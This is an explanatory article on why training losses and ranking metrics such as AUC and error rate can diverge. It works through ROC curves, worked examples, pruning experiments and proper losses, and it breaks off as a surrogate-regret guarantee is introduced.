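# Training loss and ranking metrics: why a model can improve on one and get worse on the other

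## Scores, thresholds, error rate and AUC

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, to lower the loss. The loss measures how badly the outputs fit a set of examples with known answers. People who use or compare models often care instead about whether a model puts items in the right order, such as relevant documents above irrelevant ones or sick patients above healthy ones. A ranking metric measures this. The loss and the ranking metric usually improve together, but a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other. The standard example involves the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve's name comes from military radar, where receiver operators began using the method in 1941, according to Yang and Ying (2022), in *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI*. Medicine, weather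 forecasting and machine learning adopted it later.

### One score, two uses

In the simplest setting, each item belongs to one of two classes, positive (the patient has the disease, the message is spam) or negative. The share of positives is the base rate. The model gives each item a numerical score, and a higher score means stronger support for "positive".

To classify items with the score, someone picks a threshold and counts every item above it as positive. Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, require a score strictly above the threshold, so an item exactly at the threshold counts as negative. The error rate, also called 0-1 loss, is the share of items that are misclassified. Accuracy is one minus the error rate.

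The other use of scores is sorting, which needs no threshold. *AUC Optimization vs. Error Rate Minimization* (Cortes and Mohri, 2003) gives the example of a search engine that returns several thousand documents for a query. A user looks at perhaps the top fifty, so the order matters more than whether the engine would correctly label each document as relevant or not.

An item's score affects the error rate only by being above or below the threshold. A positive item just below the threshold adds as much to the error rate as one at the bottom of the list, so two models with the same error rate can order their items quite differently.

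### From one threshold to a curve

A single error rate also lumps together two kinds of mistake. To separate them, take the true positive rate (TPR), the share of positives that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of negatives that do. With base rate π,

error rate = π × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × FPR.

The error rate depends directly on the mix of classes. If 1% of items are positive, a model that gives every item the same score, below the threshold, has an error rate of 1% but finds none of the positives. Yang and Ying give such imbalance as a main reason for preferring AUC to accuracy. The true and false positive rates that determine AUC are each calculated within one class, so neither depends on the base rate.

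The ROC curve plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis for every threshold. Both rates are 0 when the threshold is above the highest score and 1 when it is below the lowest, so the curve runs from the bottom left corner of a unit square to the top right. If every positive outscores every negative, the curve goes straight up the left edge and then along the top, and the area under it is 1. Scores that carry no information about the class give, on average, the diagonal, with an area of one half.

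That area is also the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive has the higher score. To see why, suppose no two scores are equal, so that the threshold passes the items one by one as it falls. Passing a positive moves the curve up by one over the number of positives, and passing a negative moves it right by one over the number of negatives. Each move to the right adds a column of area whose height is the share of positives already passed, which is the share that score higher than that negative. Adding up the columns averages this share over all the negatives, which gives the fraction of pairs.

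The same argument works for continuous distributions of scores. Yang and Ying write the area as the integral of TPR(t) × p₋(t) over all thresholds t, where TPR(t) is the probability that a random positive scores above t and p₋ is the density of the negatives' scores. This integral averages TPR(t) over the negatives' scores, so it equals the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative.

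Ties need a rule. When a positive and a negative share a score, the threshold passes both at once and the curve moves diagonally. The diagonal cuts a small rectangle in two, so the pair contributes half of what a correctly ordered pair would. Hence the full definition:

AUC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (number of positives × number of negatives).

Statisticians call this quantity the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic and have used it to test whether one group's values tend to exceed another's. Some papers on AUC leave out the half for ties. Yang and Ying's formula counts only strict wins, and Cortes and Mohri assume that there are no ties. The choice makes no difference for finely graded scores, but a model that gives every item the same score has an AUC of one half if ties count as half and zero if only strict wins count.

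*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) brought the link between the area and the pair count to medicine. Hanley and McNeil credited the underlying result to earlier work on perception, in which an observer gets two stimuli, one pure noise and one containing a signal, and must pick the one with the signal. The area equals the observer's chance of picking correctly, whatever the shape of the two distributions.

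Their illustration used one reader's ratings of 109 CT images, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Pairing each normal image with each abnormal one gives 2,958 pairs. The reader rated the abnormal image higher in 2,487 pairs, rated the two equally in 310, and rated the normal image higher in 161. Counting each tie as half gives a total of 2,642, or 0.893 of all pairs, which equals the area under the curve when straight lines join its points. A smooth curve fitted assuming bell-shaped distributions gave an area of 0.911. Hanley and McNeil attributed the difference to the coarseness of the five-step scale.

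### Four items worked through

A much smaller example shows all of these quantities together. It has two positives with scores 2 and −0.5, two negatives with scores 0 and −2, and a threshold of 0.

Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true label. To compute it from a score s, we treat s as log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that the item is positive. Then p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 0 means a probability of one half. The loss is log(1 + e^(−s)) for a positive item and log(1 + e^s) for a negative one.

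| Item | Score | Side of threshold | Probability of "positive" | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2 | right | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Negative | 0 | right (not strictly above) | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Positive | −0.5 | wrong | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Negative | −2 | right | 0.12 | 0.13 |

One item in four is on the wrong side of the threshold, so the error rate is 25%. The mean log loss is about 0.48, and half of the total comes from the misplaced positive. The negative with a score of 0 is classified correctly but also adds a lot to the loss, because a probability of one half is a poor forecast for an item that is certainly negative.

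Points on the ROC curve are written as (false positive rate, true positive rate). The curve starts at (0, 0). Lowering the threshold below 2 captures one of the two positives and moves the curve up to (0, 0.5). A threshold of 0 gives the same point, because the negative at 0 is not strictly above it. Lowering the threshold below 0 adds that negative and moves the curve right to (0.5, 0.5). Lowering it below −0.5 adds the other positive and moves the curve up to (0.5, 1), and lowering it below −2 adds the other negative and moves the curve right to (1, 1). The area under the curve is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the left half of the square and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the right half, so the AUC is 0.75.

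Counting pairs gives the same answer. The positive at 2 ranks above both negatives. The positive at −0.5 ranks above the negative at −2 but below the one at 0. So three of the four pairs are in the correct order.

Here accuracy and AUC are both 0.75, which is a coincidence of the numbers chosen.

### Losses on items and losses on pairs

Log loss is a pointwise loss, meaning that each item's contribution depends only on its own score and label. The error rate is also pointwise, but AUC is not. Balcan, Bansal and colleagues explain in *Robust Reductions from Ranking to Classification* that a misclassified item adds the same loss however the model classifies the others, while the loss in AUC (one minus the AUC) depends on the whole sequence. In the example, the positive at −0.5 is in a wrongly ordered pair only because a negative has a score of 0. If that negative's score dropped to −1, the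 AUC would rise to 1, even though the positive would still be at −0.5, on the wrong side of the threshold.

The usual training methods cannot train directly on the error rate or the AUC. They use gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change under a tiny change in each parameter, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Both metrics are based on counts, which a tiny change rarely alters. Raising the score of the misplaced positive from −0.5 to −0.4 leaves the error rate at 25% and the AUC at 0.75, even though the change is an improvement. When the score reaches exactly 0, the positive ties with the negative there and the AUC jumps to 0.875. Just above 0, the AUC jumps to 1 and the error rate falls to zero. *Novel and Efficient Approximations for Zero-One Loss of Linear Classifiers* (2019) points out that the gradients of the error rate and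 the pairwise ranking error are either zero or undefined.

Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the metric. Log loss can be the surrogate for the error rate. The same move from −0.5 to −0.4 lowers that item's log loss from 0.97 to 0.91, so gradient descent has a nonzero gradient to follow.

The natural surrogates for AUC are pairwise losses, which depend on the difference between two items' scores. A common choice is the log loss formula with this difference in place of the single score: for a positive with score s₊ and a negative with score s₋, the loss is log(1 + e^(−(s₊ − s₋))). It is small when the positive scores far above the negative and grows steadily as the positive falls behind. In the four-item example, the differences are 2, 4, −0.5 and 1.5, and the mean pairwise loss is about 0.33. The drawback is the number of terms, since a thousand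 positives and a thousand negatives make a million pairs.

Any surrogate loss a model trains on differs from the metric. In *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish the surrogate risk, which training minimises, from the hard pairwise error, which they want to reduce. The hard pairwise error is the probability that a positive fails to outscore a negative. The gap between training loss and metric is usually wider in practice, because people train a model on a pointwise loss such as log loss and then judge it by AUC.

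### What AUC ignores

The gap between training loss and AUC arises because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while a smooth loss has to depend on their size.

Suppose we replace every score s by h(s), where h is a strictly increasing function, meaning that h(a) is greater than h(b) whenever a is greater than b. Every pair of items keeps its order, and tied items stay tied, so the AUC doesn't change. The whole ROC curve also stays the same, which Gneiting and Walz list among its basic properties. Most losses do change under such a transformation. The table applies two simple transformations to the four items.

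| Scores | AUC | Error rate at threshold 0 | Mean log loss | Mean pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.75 | 25% | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| All doubled | 0.75 | 25% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| All lowered by 3 | 0.75 | 50% | 1.22 | 0.33 |

Lowering every score by 3 more than doubles the log loss and pushes both positives below the threshold, but it does not change the order of the list. The pairwise loss stays the same because it depends only on the differences between scores. Doubling the scores does change the pairwise loss, but again not the order. Training on pairs therefore stops a uniform shift from changing the loss without changing AUC, but a change in scale can still do so, which matters whenever scores grow during training.

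The function must be strictly increasing. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on diagnosing and adjusting proxy estimates, warns that a function that is only non-decreasing can turn different scores into ties and so change the AUC. For example, rounding the four scores to whole numbers, with halves going up, ties the positive at −0.5 with the negative at 0. This raises the AUC from 0.75 to 0.875 without adding any information.

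The invariance also limits what can be repaired after training. A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the items given a probability of 0.8 turn out positive. AUC does not measure calibration, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes, so a model can rank perfectly and still predict probabilities that are far off. Recalibration can correct the probabilities by passing the finished scores through a fitted increasing function. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) argues that no such method, including isotonic regression, can improve a model's ability to tell the classes apart. However, isotonic regression fits a step function, whose flat steps create ties that can shift the AUC slightly. A strictly increasing function leaves the AUC unchanged, and a model that ranks poorly needs retraining, better input features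 or replacement.

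## Equal error rate, different AUC

Swapping scores among items above the threshold, or among items below it, doesn't change the error rate but usually changes the AUC. Counting pairs of one positive and one negative item gives the lowest and highest AUC these swaps can produce.

### How far the AUC can move

Suppose a classifier makes k errors on m positives and n negatives. Of these errors, x are false positives (negatives that score above the threshold) and k − x are false negatives (positives that do not). The mn pairs of one positive and one negative then fall into four groups.

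| Positive | Negative | Number of pairs | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| above | below | (m − k + x)(n − x) | always right |
| below | above | (k − x)x | always wrong |
| above | above | (m − k + x)x | free |
| below | below | (k − x)(n − x) | free |

The AUC is lowest when every free pair is in the wrong order, which happens when the false positives sit at the very top of the list and the false negatives at the very bottom. Only the first row then counts:

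lowest AUC = (m − k + x)(n − x) / (mn) = 1 − x/n − (k − x)/m + x(k − x)/(mn).

The AUC is highest when the errors are all near misses, with the false positives just above the threshold and the false negatives just below it. Only the second row is then lost:

highest AUC = 1 − x(k − x)/(mn).

The four-item example had one false negative and no false positives, so its AUC could have been anything from 0.5 to 1, and was in fact 0.75.

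*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) derives the same limits from the shape of the curve. A threshold fixes one point on the ROC curve, and the curve never falls from left to right. If se is the true positive rate at that point and sp is one minus the false positive rate, the area under the curve lies between se × sp and se + sp − se × sp. With se = 0.8 and sp = 0.75, the limits are 0.60 and 0.95.

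The table applies the formulas to 100 items with ten errors, so the error rate is 10% in every row. The last two columns give the mean and standard deviation of the AUC over all possible orderings of the items on each side of the threshold.

| Positives | Negatives | False positives | False negatives | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.097 |
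| 10 | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0.472 | 0.972 | 0.72 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.889 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.015 |
| 50 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.017 |

In the first row, all the scores lie below the threshold, so the classifier labels every example negative. The error rate then doesn't depend on the order of the scores, and the AUC can take any value. The third row has the same class sizes and the same error rate, but all ten errors are false positives, so the AUC cannot fall below 0.889. With classes of equal size, the limits on the AUC are much closer together than with five errors of each kind among 10 positives and 90 negatives.

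The formula for the lowest AUC implies that a model with k errors has an AUC of at least one minus k divided by the size of the smaller class, however the errors are split between the classes. When 1% of items are positive, an error rate of 0.1% therefore guarantees an AUC of at least 0.9, while at an error rate of 1% the AUC could be as low as 0.

Knowing more than one threshold narrows the range of possible AUCs. Xu and Tan (2026), in *Sharp identification and finite-sample inference for AUC from binned data*, consider data that give each item's place in a set of ordered bins but not its exact score. We still know the order of two items in different bins, so the width of the range equals the share of positive-negative pairs that fall in the same bin. A single threshold gives two bins. Their main example uses age, in six bins, as the score for separating patients whose heart recordings were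 labelled as showing a heart attack from those with normal recordings. Counting each same-bin pair as half gives an AUC of 0.742, within a possible range of 0.666 to 0.818.

The ends of such a range require unusual scores. To reach the bottom, the scores within each bin must be informative but rank the negatives above the positives. Xu and Tan measure this information by how much it would reduce the squared error of guessing a patient's group. They find that to bring the AUC down to 0.70, it would have to reduce that error by about 15%, as a weighted average over the bins. The full range thus shows what is arithmetically possible at a given error rate, not what a typical classifier does.

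### The average over all rankings

Cortes and Mohri tackled that question in 2003 by averaging over every ranking with a given number of errors, treating all of them as equally likely. For a fixed number x of false positives, they found

mean AUC = 1 − ½ × (x/n + (k − x)/m).

Their proof adds up the average positions of the misclassified items, but symmetry gives the same mean AUC. Over all possible orders, each free pair is ranked correctly half the time, so the mean is midway between the lowest and highest AUC. This mean also equals the average of the accuracy on the positives and the accuracy on the negatives.

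When only the total number of errors k is fixed, x can vary, and some values of x allow many more rankings than others. Weighting each by its number of rankings gives their main result:

mean AUC = 1 − k/(m + n) − [(n − m)²(m + n + 1)/(4mn)] × [k/(m + n) − S(m + n, k − 1)/S(m + n + 1, k)],

where S(N, j) is the number of ways to choose at most j items out of N. With equal classes, n − m is zero, the long term vanishes and the mean AUC equals the accuracy. With unequal classes the two differ, although the mean AUC still rises steadily as accuracy rises. An earlier analysis had left out the weighting and concluded that the two were always equal.

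Cortes and Mohri conceded that if lower error brings higher AUC on average, "there seems nothing to be gained" on average from algorithms built to maximise AUC. Their argument for such algorithms therefore depends on how much AUC varies around that average.

For fixed x, their variance formula reduces to a sum of two terms, one for each side of the threshold, divided by (mn)². A side with p positives and q negatives contributes pq(p + q + 1)/12 to the sum. The standard deviations in the table above come from this formula. When only k is fixed, the variance also includes the spread of the means across values of x. Cortes and Mohri found that the standard deviation grows with the number of errors and with the imbalance between the classes. Even with equal classes, it is zero only when there are no errors.

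How well this result applies to real classifiers depends on whether all rankings with k errors are equally likely, as the formula assumes. For 10 positives, 90 negatives and ten errors, the formula gives a mean AUC of only 0.51, because about 80% of the rankings it counts place every item below the threshold in random order. Few people would deploy a model that did this. Cortes and Mohri acknowledged that items ranked very high or very low might be less likely to be errors, but said that they could not justify assuming so in general.

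A model that has learned something should make more near misses than large ones, which pushes the AUC towards the top of its range. Suppose the scores of the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, with a threshold midway between them and an error rate of 10%. The centres are then 2.56 standard deviations apart, and the standard formula, which Sameni also gives, puts the AUC at 0.965. The equal-likelihood mean for 50 items of each class is 0.90, more than three of its standard deviations lower.

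A master's thesis by Huang (2015), *A Simulation Study for Evaluating the Area Under the ROC Curve*, found the same tendency in simulated data. Huang fitted logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to sets of 1,000 items. The AUCs exceeded the Cortes-Mohri mean by about 0.19 to 0.20 on average with equal classes and by 0.27 to 0.32 when 10% of items were positive. Part of this gap comes from the design, because Huang drew each threshold at random between 0 and 1, and a badly placed threshold adds errors without changing the order of the items.

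Huang also found that the formula holds only when the number of errors is no larger than the smaller class. With 100 positives, 900 negatives and 200 errors, the sum over x includes cases with more false negatives than there are positives, and the formula gives an impossible mean AUC of −0.143. Cortes and Mohri's plots stay within this limit on errors.

### The RankBoost comparison

To show that the spread matters in practice, Cortes and Mohri compared two algorithms, RankBoost and AUCsplit. RankBoost combines many simple rules, each a cut-off on one feature, to reduce the number of wrongly ordered pairs. AUCsplit grows a decision tree, which sorts items into groups, called leaves, through a series of questions about their features. It chooses each question by its effect on AUC. *Improving the AUC of Probabilistic Estimation Trees*, by the designers of that criterion, argues that the usual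 criteria, which aim at accuracy, are not necessarily the best for estimating probabilities.

RankBoost had a higher AUC but lower accuracy than AUCsplit on all five public data sets used to test both methods. On a breast cancer set, RankBoost's AUC was 80.4% against 59.3% for AUCsplit, and its accuracy was 65.5% against 69.5%. On a set of yeast proteins, its AUC was 78.5% against 73.3%, but its accuracy was only 45.3% against 71.1%. Labelling every protein with the more common class would have been right 69% of the time, so RankBoost's threshold was probably in the wrong place. It is easy to misplace the threshold for a method trained on pairs, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the training objective unchanged.

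These results show AUC and accuracy moving in opposite directions on real data. They are weak evidence that training for low error harms the ranking, because both methods aim at AUC. One method also builds a single tree while the other adds up many rules, and the AUCsplit figures come from an earlier publication.

Cortes and Mohri report the comparison that would test the claim only as a remark in their conclusion. In separate experiments, they observed that AdaBoost, a related algorithm designed for classification, had significantly lower error rates than RankBoost and AUCs close to RankBoost's. They gave no figures and left the explanation to further study. AdaBoost trains on a pointwise loss that also rewards good ranking. On this evidence, its AUC was little or no lower than that of RankBoost.

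*Does it pay to optimize AUC?* (2023) points out that when a method trained for AUC disappoints, the fault may lie with the metric or with an optimiser that failed to find the best solution. To separate the two, it introduces an algorithm that finds the linear classifier with the highest possible AUC on data with two features. The problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of features but is NP-complete when that number can grow, so exact optimisation is more useful for research than in practice.

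### How pruning a tree can lower the AUC

Decision trees offer a clearer view of how ordinary training can discard order while leaving the error rate alone. A tree classifies each item by the majority class in its leaf. It can also rank items, using the share of positives in the leaf as the score. Suppose a tree has sorted 30 training items into three leaves:

| Leaf | Positives | Negatives | Score | Label | Errors |
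|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | positive | 1 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 0.6 | positive | 4 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 0.2 | negative | 2 |

The tree makes 7 errors in 30. The 17 positives and 13 negatives form 17 × 13 = 221 pairs. The 9 positives in A outrank the 12 negatives in B and C, which gives 108 correct pairs, and the 6 positives in B outrank the 8 negatives in C, which gives another 48. Within the leaves there are 9 + 24 + 16 = 49 tied pairs, which count half each and add 24.5. The AUC is 180.5/221, or about 0.817.

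Merging A and B produces one leaf with 15 positives and 5 negatives. The leaf is still labeled "positive", and the tree still makes 7 errors. But 36 correctly ordered pairs and 6 incorrectly ordered pairs have become ties, and because each tie counts as half a pair, the net loss is 15 pairs. The AUC falls to 165.5/221, or about 0.749. This is the midpoint of the range possible with these error counts, because only two scores remain, one on each side of the threshold.

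Anyone choosing between these trees by error rate would prefer the smaller one for its simplicity, since the extra leaf doesn't reduce the error rate. But with the leaf shares as probabilities, the merger raises the mean log loss from 0.50 to 0.54.

Provost and Domingos (2003), in *Tree Induction for Probability-Based Ranking*, identified this as a common effect of pruning, which cuts branches from a fully grown tree when they do not seem to improve accuracy. Pruning removes false distinctions learned from accidents of the training data, but also real differences in probability that don't change any label. They demonstrated this with 100,000 training examples drawn from two overlapping bell curves. C4.5, then a standard tree program, pruned its tree to a single split close to the best cut-off, so all items on the same side got the same score. A version without pruning followed the true probabilities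 closely.

Their tests on 25 public data sets showed a smaller difference. They split each set at random 20 times, using two thirds for training and one third for testing. The unpruned version, which they called C4.4, also used the Laplace correction. This changes a leaf's score for a class from k/N to (k + 1)/(N + C), where N is the number of training items in the leaf, k is the number of those items that belong to the class, and C is the number of classes. C4.4 had a higher AUC than ordinary C4.5 on 18 data sets and a lower one on 6, with an average gain of 2.0 percentage points. When they gave the pruned trees the same correction, the average gain from not pruning fell to 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The unpruned trees then had a higher AUC on 13 sets, the same AUC on 3 and a lower one on 9.

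The effect of pruning on AUC varied widely between data sets. Leaving the tree unpruned raised the AUC on a hepatitis set from 68.4% to 76.7%, but lowered it on a set of voting records from 98.2% to 94.6%. Provost and Domingos suggested that a larger tree makes finer distinctions but has fewer training items in each leaf, which makes the leaf's score less reliable. They expected unpruned trees to gain the advantage as data sets grew.

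The Laplace correction itself is a clearer example because it can change the order of a tree's leaves but not the majority class in any leaf, so the error rate stays the same. A leaf with 5 positives out of 5 has an uncorrected score of 1 and ranks above a leaf with 98 out of 100. After the correction, their scores are 0.86 and 0.97, so the larger leaf ranks higher. Applied to the pruned trees, the correction raised the AUC on 21 of the 25 sets and lowered it on 2, with an average gain of 1.7 points. On a set of sonar recordings, it raised the AUC from 70.5% to 76.2%.

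*Learning When Training Data are Costly* (Weiss and Provost, 2003) reports error rate and AUC for pruned and unpruned C4.5 trees on 26 data sets, averaged over 30 runs. Pruning lowered AUC on 15 sets and raised it on 11. On 12 of the 26, pruning improved one metric and worsened the other, although many of the differences were tiny. Some of the larger differences appear below.

| Data set | Error rate, unpruned | Error rate, pruned | AUC, unpruned | AUC, pruned |
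|---|---|---|---|---|
| solar-flare | 19.98% | 19.16% | 0.627 | 0.515 |
| car | 8.85% | 9.51% | 0.879 | 0.931 |
| crx (credit approval) | 20.39% | 20.99% | 0.852 | 0.889 |
| move | 28.57% | 27.54% | 0.734 | 0.762 |
| letter-a | 2.78% | 2.80% | 0.772 | 0.500 |

On the solar-flare dataset, pruning removed a few errors, but the tree lost most of its ability to rank. On the car and credit datasets, pruning added errors but improved the ranking, and on the move dataset it improved both measures. The three-leaf example therefore shows only one possible effect of pruning.

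The solar-flare result is safer evidence than the result on the letter-a set, where the task is to tell the letter "a" from the other letters. The letter-a error rates are almost identical and the gap in AUC is huge, but the figures are hard to reconcile. An AUC of exactly 0.500 suggests a tree pruned to a single leaf. Such a tree would label every item negative, and since 3.9% of the items are the letter "a", its error rate would be 3.9%, not 2.80%.

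Weiss and Provost mainly studied which mix of classes to train on when the number of training examples is limited. The two metrics diverged more here than they did with pruning. The natural mix generally did well on error rate, while an even mix did well on AUC and was among the best choices on 19 of the 26 sets. With unpruned trees on letter-a, raising the share of positives in the training data from 3.9% to 80% increased the AUC from 0.772 to 0.954, but it also increased the error rate from 2.78% to 12.37%. Weiss and Provost had already adjusted the leaf probabilities for the changed mix, so a failure to correct for it does not explain the extra errors.

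These experiments date from a time when single decision trees, judged by accuracy and size, were a standard tool, and most of the data sets were small. Even then, Provost and Domingos found that the effect of pruning largely vanished under bagging, which trains many trees on random resamples of the data and averages their scores. Bagging C4.5 trees raised the AUC by 7.3 points on average and accuracy by 2.8. Among bagged trees, the unpruned version did better on 11 data sets and worse on 9, with a slightly lower average AUC. The size of the pruning effect in 2003 is therefore a poor guide to modern models, but the arithmetic of the three leaves applies to any model selected by error rate alone.

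### Is AUC the better measure?

AUC can separate models with the same error rate, which may make it the better measure. Ling, Huang and Zhang (2003), in *AUC*, set out to prove that it is. Their first example has two classifiers that each rank five positives and five negatives and label the top five as positive. Both make one false positive and one false negative, for an error rate of 20%. One has an AUC of 24/25 and the other 16/25, the highest and lowest values possible with these errors.

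They proved the limits for this special case, in which the classes are equal in size and the threshold is in the middle of the list. At accuracy r, the AUC lies between r² and 1 − (1 − r)². The ranges for different accuracies overlap, so a less accurate classifier can also have a higher AUC. In another of their examples, a classifier with a 40% error rate has an AUC of 21/25, while one with a 20% error rate has an AUC of 16/25. The example compares the best possible ranking at the higher error rate with the worst possible ranking at the lower one.

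AUC and accuracy sometimes conflict, so Ling and colleagues counted how often they do. They defined the degree of consistency as the share of pairs in which both measures score the same ranking higher, out of all pairs of rankings that neither measure ties. The degree of discriminancy is the number of pairs that AUC separates but accuracy ties, divided by the number that accuracy separates but AUC ties. They called AUC the better measure if consistency exceeded one half and discriminancy exceeded 1.

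Ling and colleagues then listed every possible ranking of 4 to 16 items with equal numbers in each class. With 16 items, AUC and accuracy ordered about 55.4 million pairs of rankings the same way and 3.9 million in opposite ways, a consistency of 0.935. AUC separated 21.2 million pairs that tied on accuracy, while accuracy separated 1.1 million that tied on AUC, a discriminancy of 18.9. About a quarter of all pairs therefore had equal accuracy but different AUC, and the two measures conflicted on about 5%. They took consistency to be approaching 0.94 and discriminancy 19 as lists grew longer, but both were still changing at 16 items.

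Their general proof covers only classes of equal size and a threshold in the middle, so it leaves out unequal classes, where the gap between the measures is widest. Like the Cortes-Mohri mean, it gives every ranking the same weight. The definition of "better" is also questionable, because a measure that separates more models is more useful only if the differences it detects matter for the task. For someone who makes yes-or-no decisions at a fixed threshold, two classifiers with the same numbers of false positives and false negatives are equally good, even if they rank the examples differently.

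Ling and colleagues nevertheless concluded that AUC should replace accuracy in comparisons of learning algorithms. They cited their own finding that naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, was significantly better than decision trees on AUC, although the two had long looked very similar on accuracy. Later comparisons were less favourable to AUC. Berrar (2014) cites a 2013 study of ranking measures that advised against AUC and recommended the H-measure instead, and broader work that found the common metrics capture quite different aspects of performance.

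Researchers still disagree about AUC. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) warns that a model's AUC may not predict its accuracy in an application, where someone has to choose a threshold. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) objects to the habit of treating every divergence from accuracy as a fault in AUC. Accuracy depends on the mix of classes, weights false positives and false negatives equally, and ignores how confident the model was.

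## Which pointwise losses also give the best ranking

Only some pointwise losses lead to the best possible order. We assume for now that data are unlimited and that the model can represent any function of its inputs. Training can then reach the lowest possible expected loss, so any remaining fault in the order comes from the choice of loss.

### The best possible order

Items with identical inputs can have different labels. For example, two patients with the same age and test results may differ in whether they have a disease. Let η(x), pronounced "eta", be the probability that an item with inputs x is positive.

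Suppose one item has an η of 0.9 and another has 0.6. The chance that the first is positive and the second negative is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the chance of the reverse is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. AUC counts only pairs with one positive and one negative, so ranking the first item higher is right six times as often as it is wrong. For any two items with values η and η′, the difference between these chances is η(1 − η′) − η′(1 − η) = η − η′, so the item with the larger value should rank higher. Menon and Williamson (2016), in *Bipartite Ranking*, prove that every score that strictly increases with η has the highest possible AUC.

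The highest possible AUC is usually below 1, because a positive item sometimes has a lower η than a negative one. With base rate π, it equals

best AUC = ½ + (average of |η − η′|) / (4π(1 − π)),

where the average is over two items drawn independently at random.

In the three-leaf tree from the previous section, for example, the leaves had shares of positives of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. If these are the true probabilities in three equally common groups, and group membership is the only input, the base rate is 0.567 and the average difference is 0.311. The best AUC is therefore 0.817, the same as the unpruned tree's.

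### What each loss does with three groups

An unrestricted model can give each group a separate score, so its training loss is lowest when each group's score minimises η × (loss on a positive) + (1 − η) × (loss on a negative).

With a threshold of 0, any scores above 0 for the first two groups and any score below 0 for the third give the lowest error rate, 23.3%. The AUC, however, is 0.817 if the first two groups are in the right order, 0.749 if they tie and 0.681 if they are reversed.

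Support vector machines (SVMs), a widely used type of classifier, use hinge loss, which equals max(0, 1 − s) for a positive item with score s and max(0, 1 + s) for a negative one. For scores between −1 and 1, the expected loss in a group is 1 − (2η − 1)s. This is a straight line in s, so the loss is lowest at s = 1 if η is above one half and at s = −1 if it is below. The groups at 0.9 and 0.6 therefore both get a score of 1, and more data would not separate them.

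With log loss, by contrast, the expected loss in a group changes as the score rises at a rate equal to the predicted probability minus η. The loss is lowest when the two are equal, so the best score is the log-odds of η. For exponential loss, e^(−s) for a positive and e^s for a negative, the best score is half the log-odds. For squared loss, (1 − s)² for a positive and (1 + s)² for a negative, it is 2η − 1. All three scores increase with η.

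| Loss | Score at η = 0.9 | Score at η = 0.6 | Score at η = 0.2 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | any above 0 | any above 0 | any below 0 | 0.681, 0.749 or 0.817 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.749 |
| Exponential | 1.10 | 0.20 | −0.69 | 0.817 |
| Log | 2.20 | 0.41 | −1.39 | 0.817 |
| Squared | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.817 |

Log loss, exponential loss and squared loss are proper: their expected value is lowest when the model's scores, converted to probabilities, equal the true probabilities η. Menon and Williamson use a standard formula to write any proper loss as a weighted total of classification losses over every threshold c between 0 and 1. At threshold c, a false positive adds a loss of c and a false negative adds 1 − c, so the expected loss is lowest when we call an item positive if η exceeds c. The error rate puts all the weight on c = ½. Log loss gives threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1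 − c)), which is at least 4 everywhere. Minimising log loss therefore means putting every item on the correct side of every threshold, which determines the whole order.

Menon and Williamson also show that an optimal classifier is guaranteed to contain enough information to recover the best ranking only if η takes exactly two values, one on each side of one half, or is constant at some value other than one half. Noise-free data, where every η is 0 or 1, meet this condition. The three groups do not, because an optimal classifier gives the groups at 0.9 and 0.6 the same label, and no adjustment to that label can separate them.

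Giving more weight to one class changes the best threshold but not the order of the optimal scores. *Bipartite Ranking through Minimization of Univariate Loss* (Kotłowski, Dembczyński and Hüllermeier, 2011) shows that, under log loss or exponential loss, class weights add the same constant to every optimal score. Weiss and Provost found that changing the mix of classes changed AUC, but they grew trees from limited data, where the mix also affects which distinctions the tree can learn.

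### How much a small excess loss guarantees

Real training never reaches the exact minimum of the loss, so it matters how well a model ranks when its loss is near the minimum. A model's regret is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any function could achieve. Its AUC regret is the best possible AUC minus its own AUC. A surrogate loss is consistent for AUC if AUC regret goes to zero whenever surrogate regret does.

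The error rate fails this test. In the three-group example, a classifier that gives the first two groups the same score has no regret in error rate but a regret of 0.068 in AUC. Kotłowski and colleagues conclude that no useful formula can bound AUC regret in terms of error-rate regret. The bound from the previous section still holds, so AUC is at least one minus the number of errors divided by the size of the smaller class. But noise keeps the error rate in this example at 23.3% or more, and even at that minimum the bound guarantees an AUC of only 0.46.

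For proper losses, Agarwal (2014), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, derives a guarantee in three steps.

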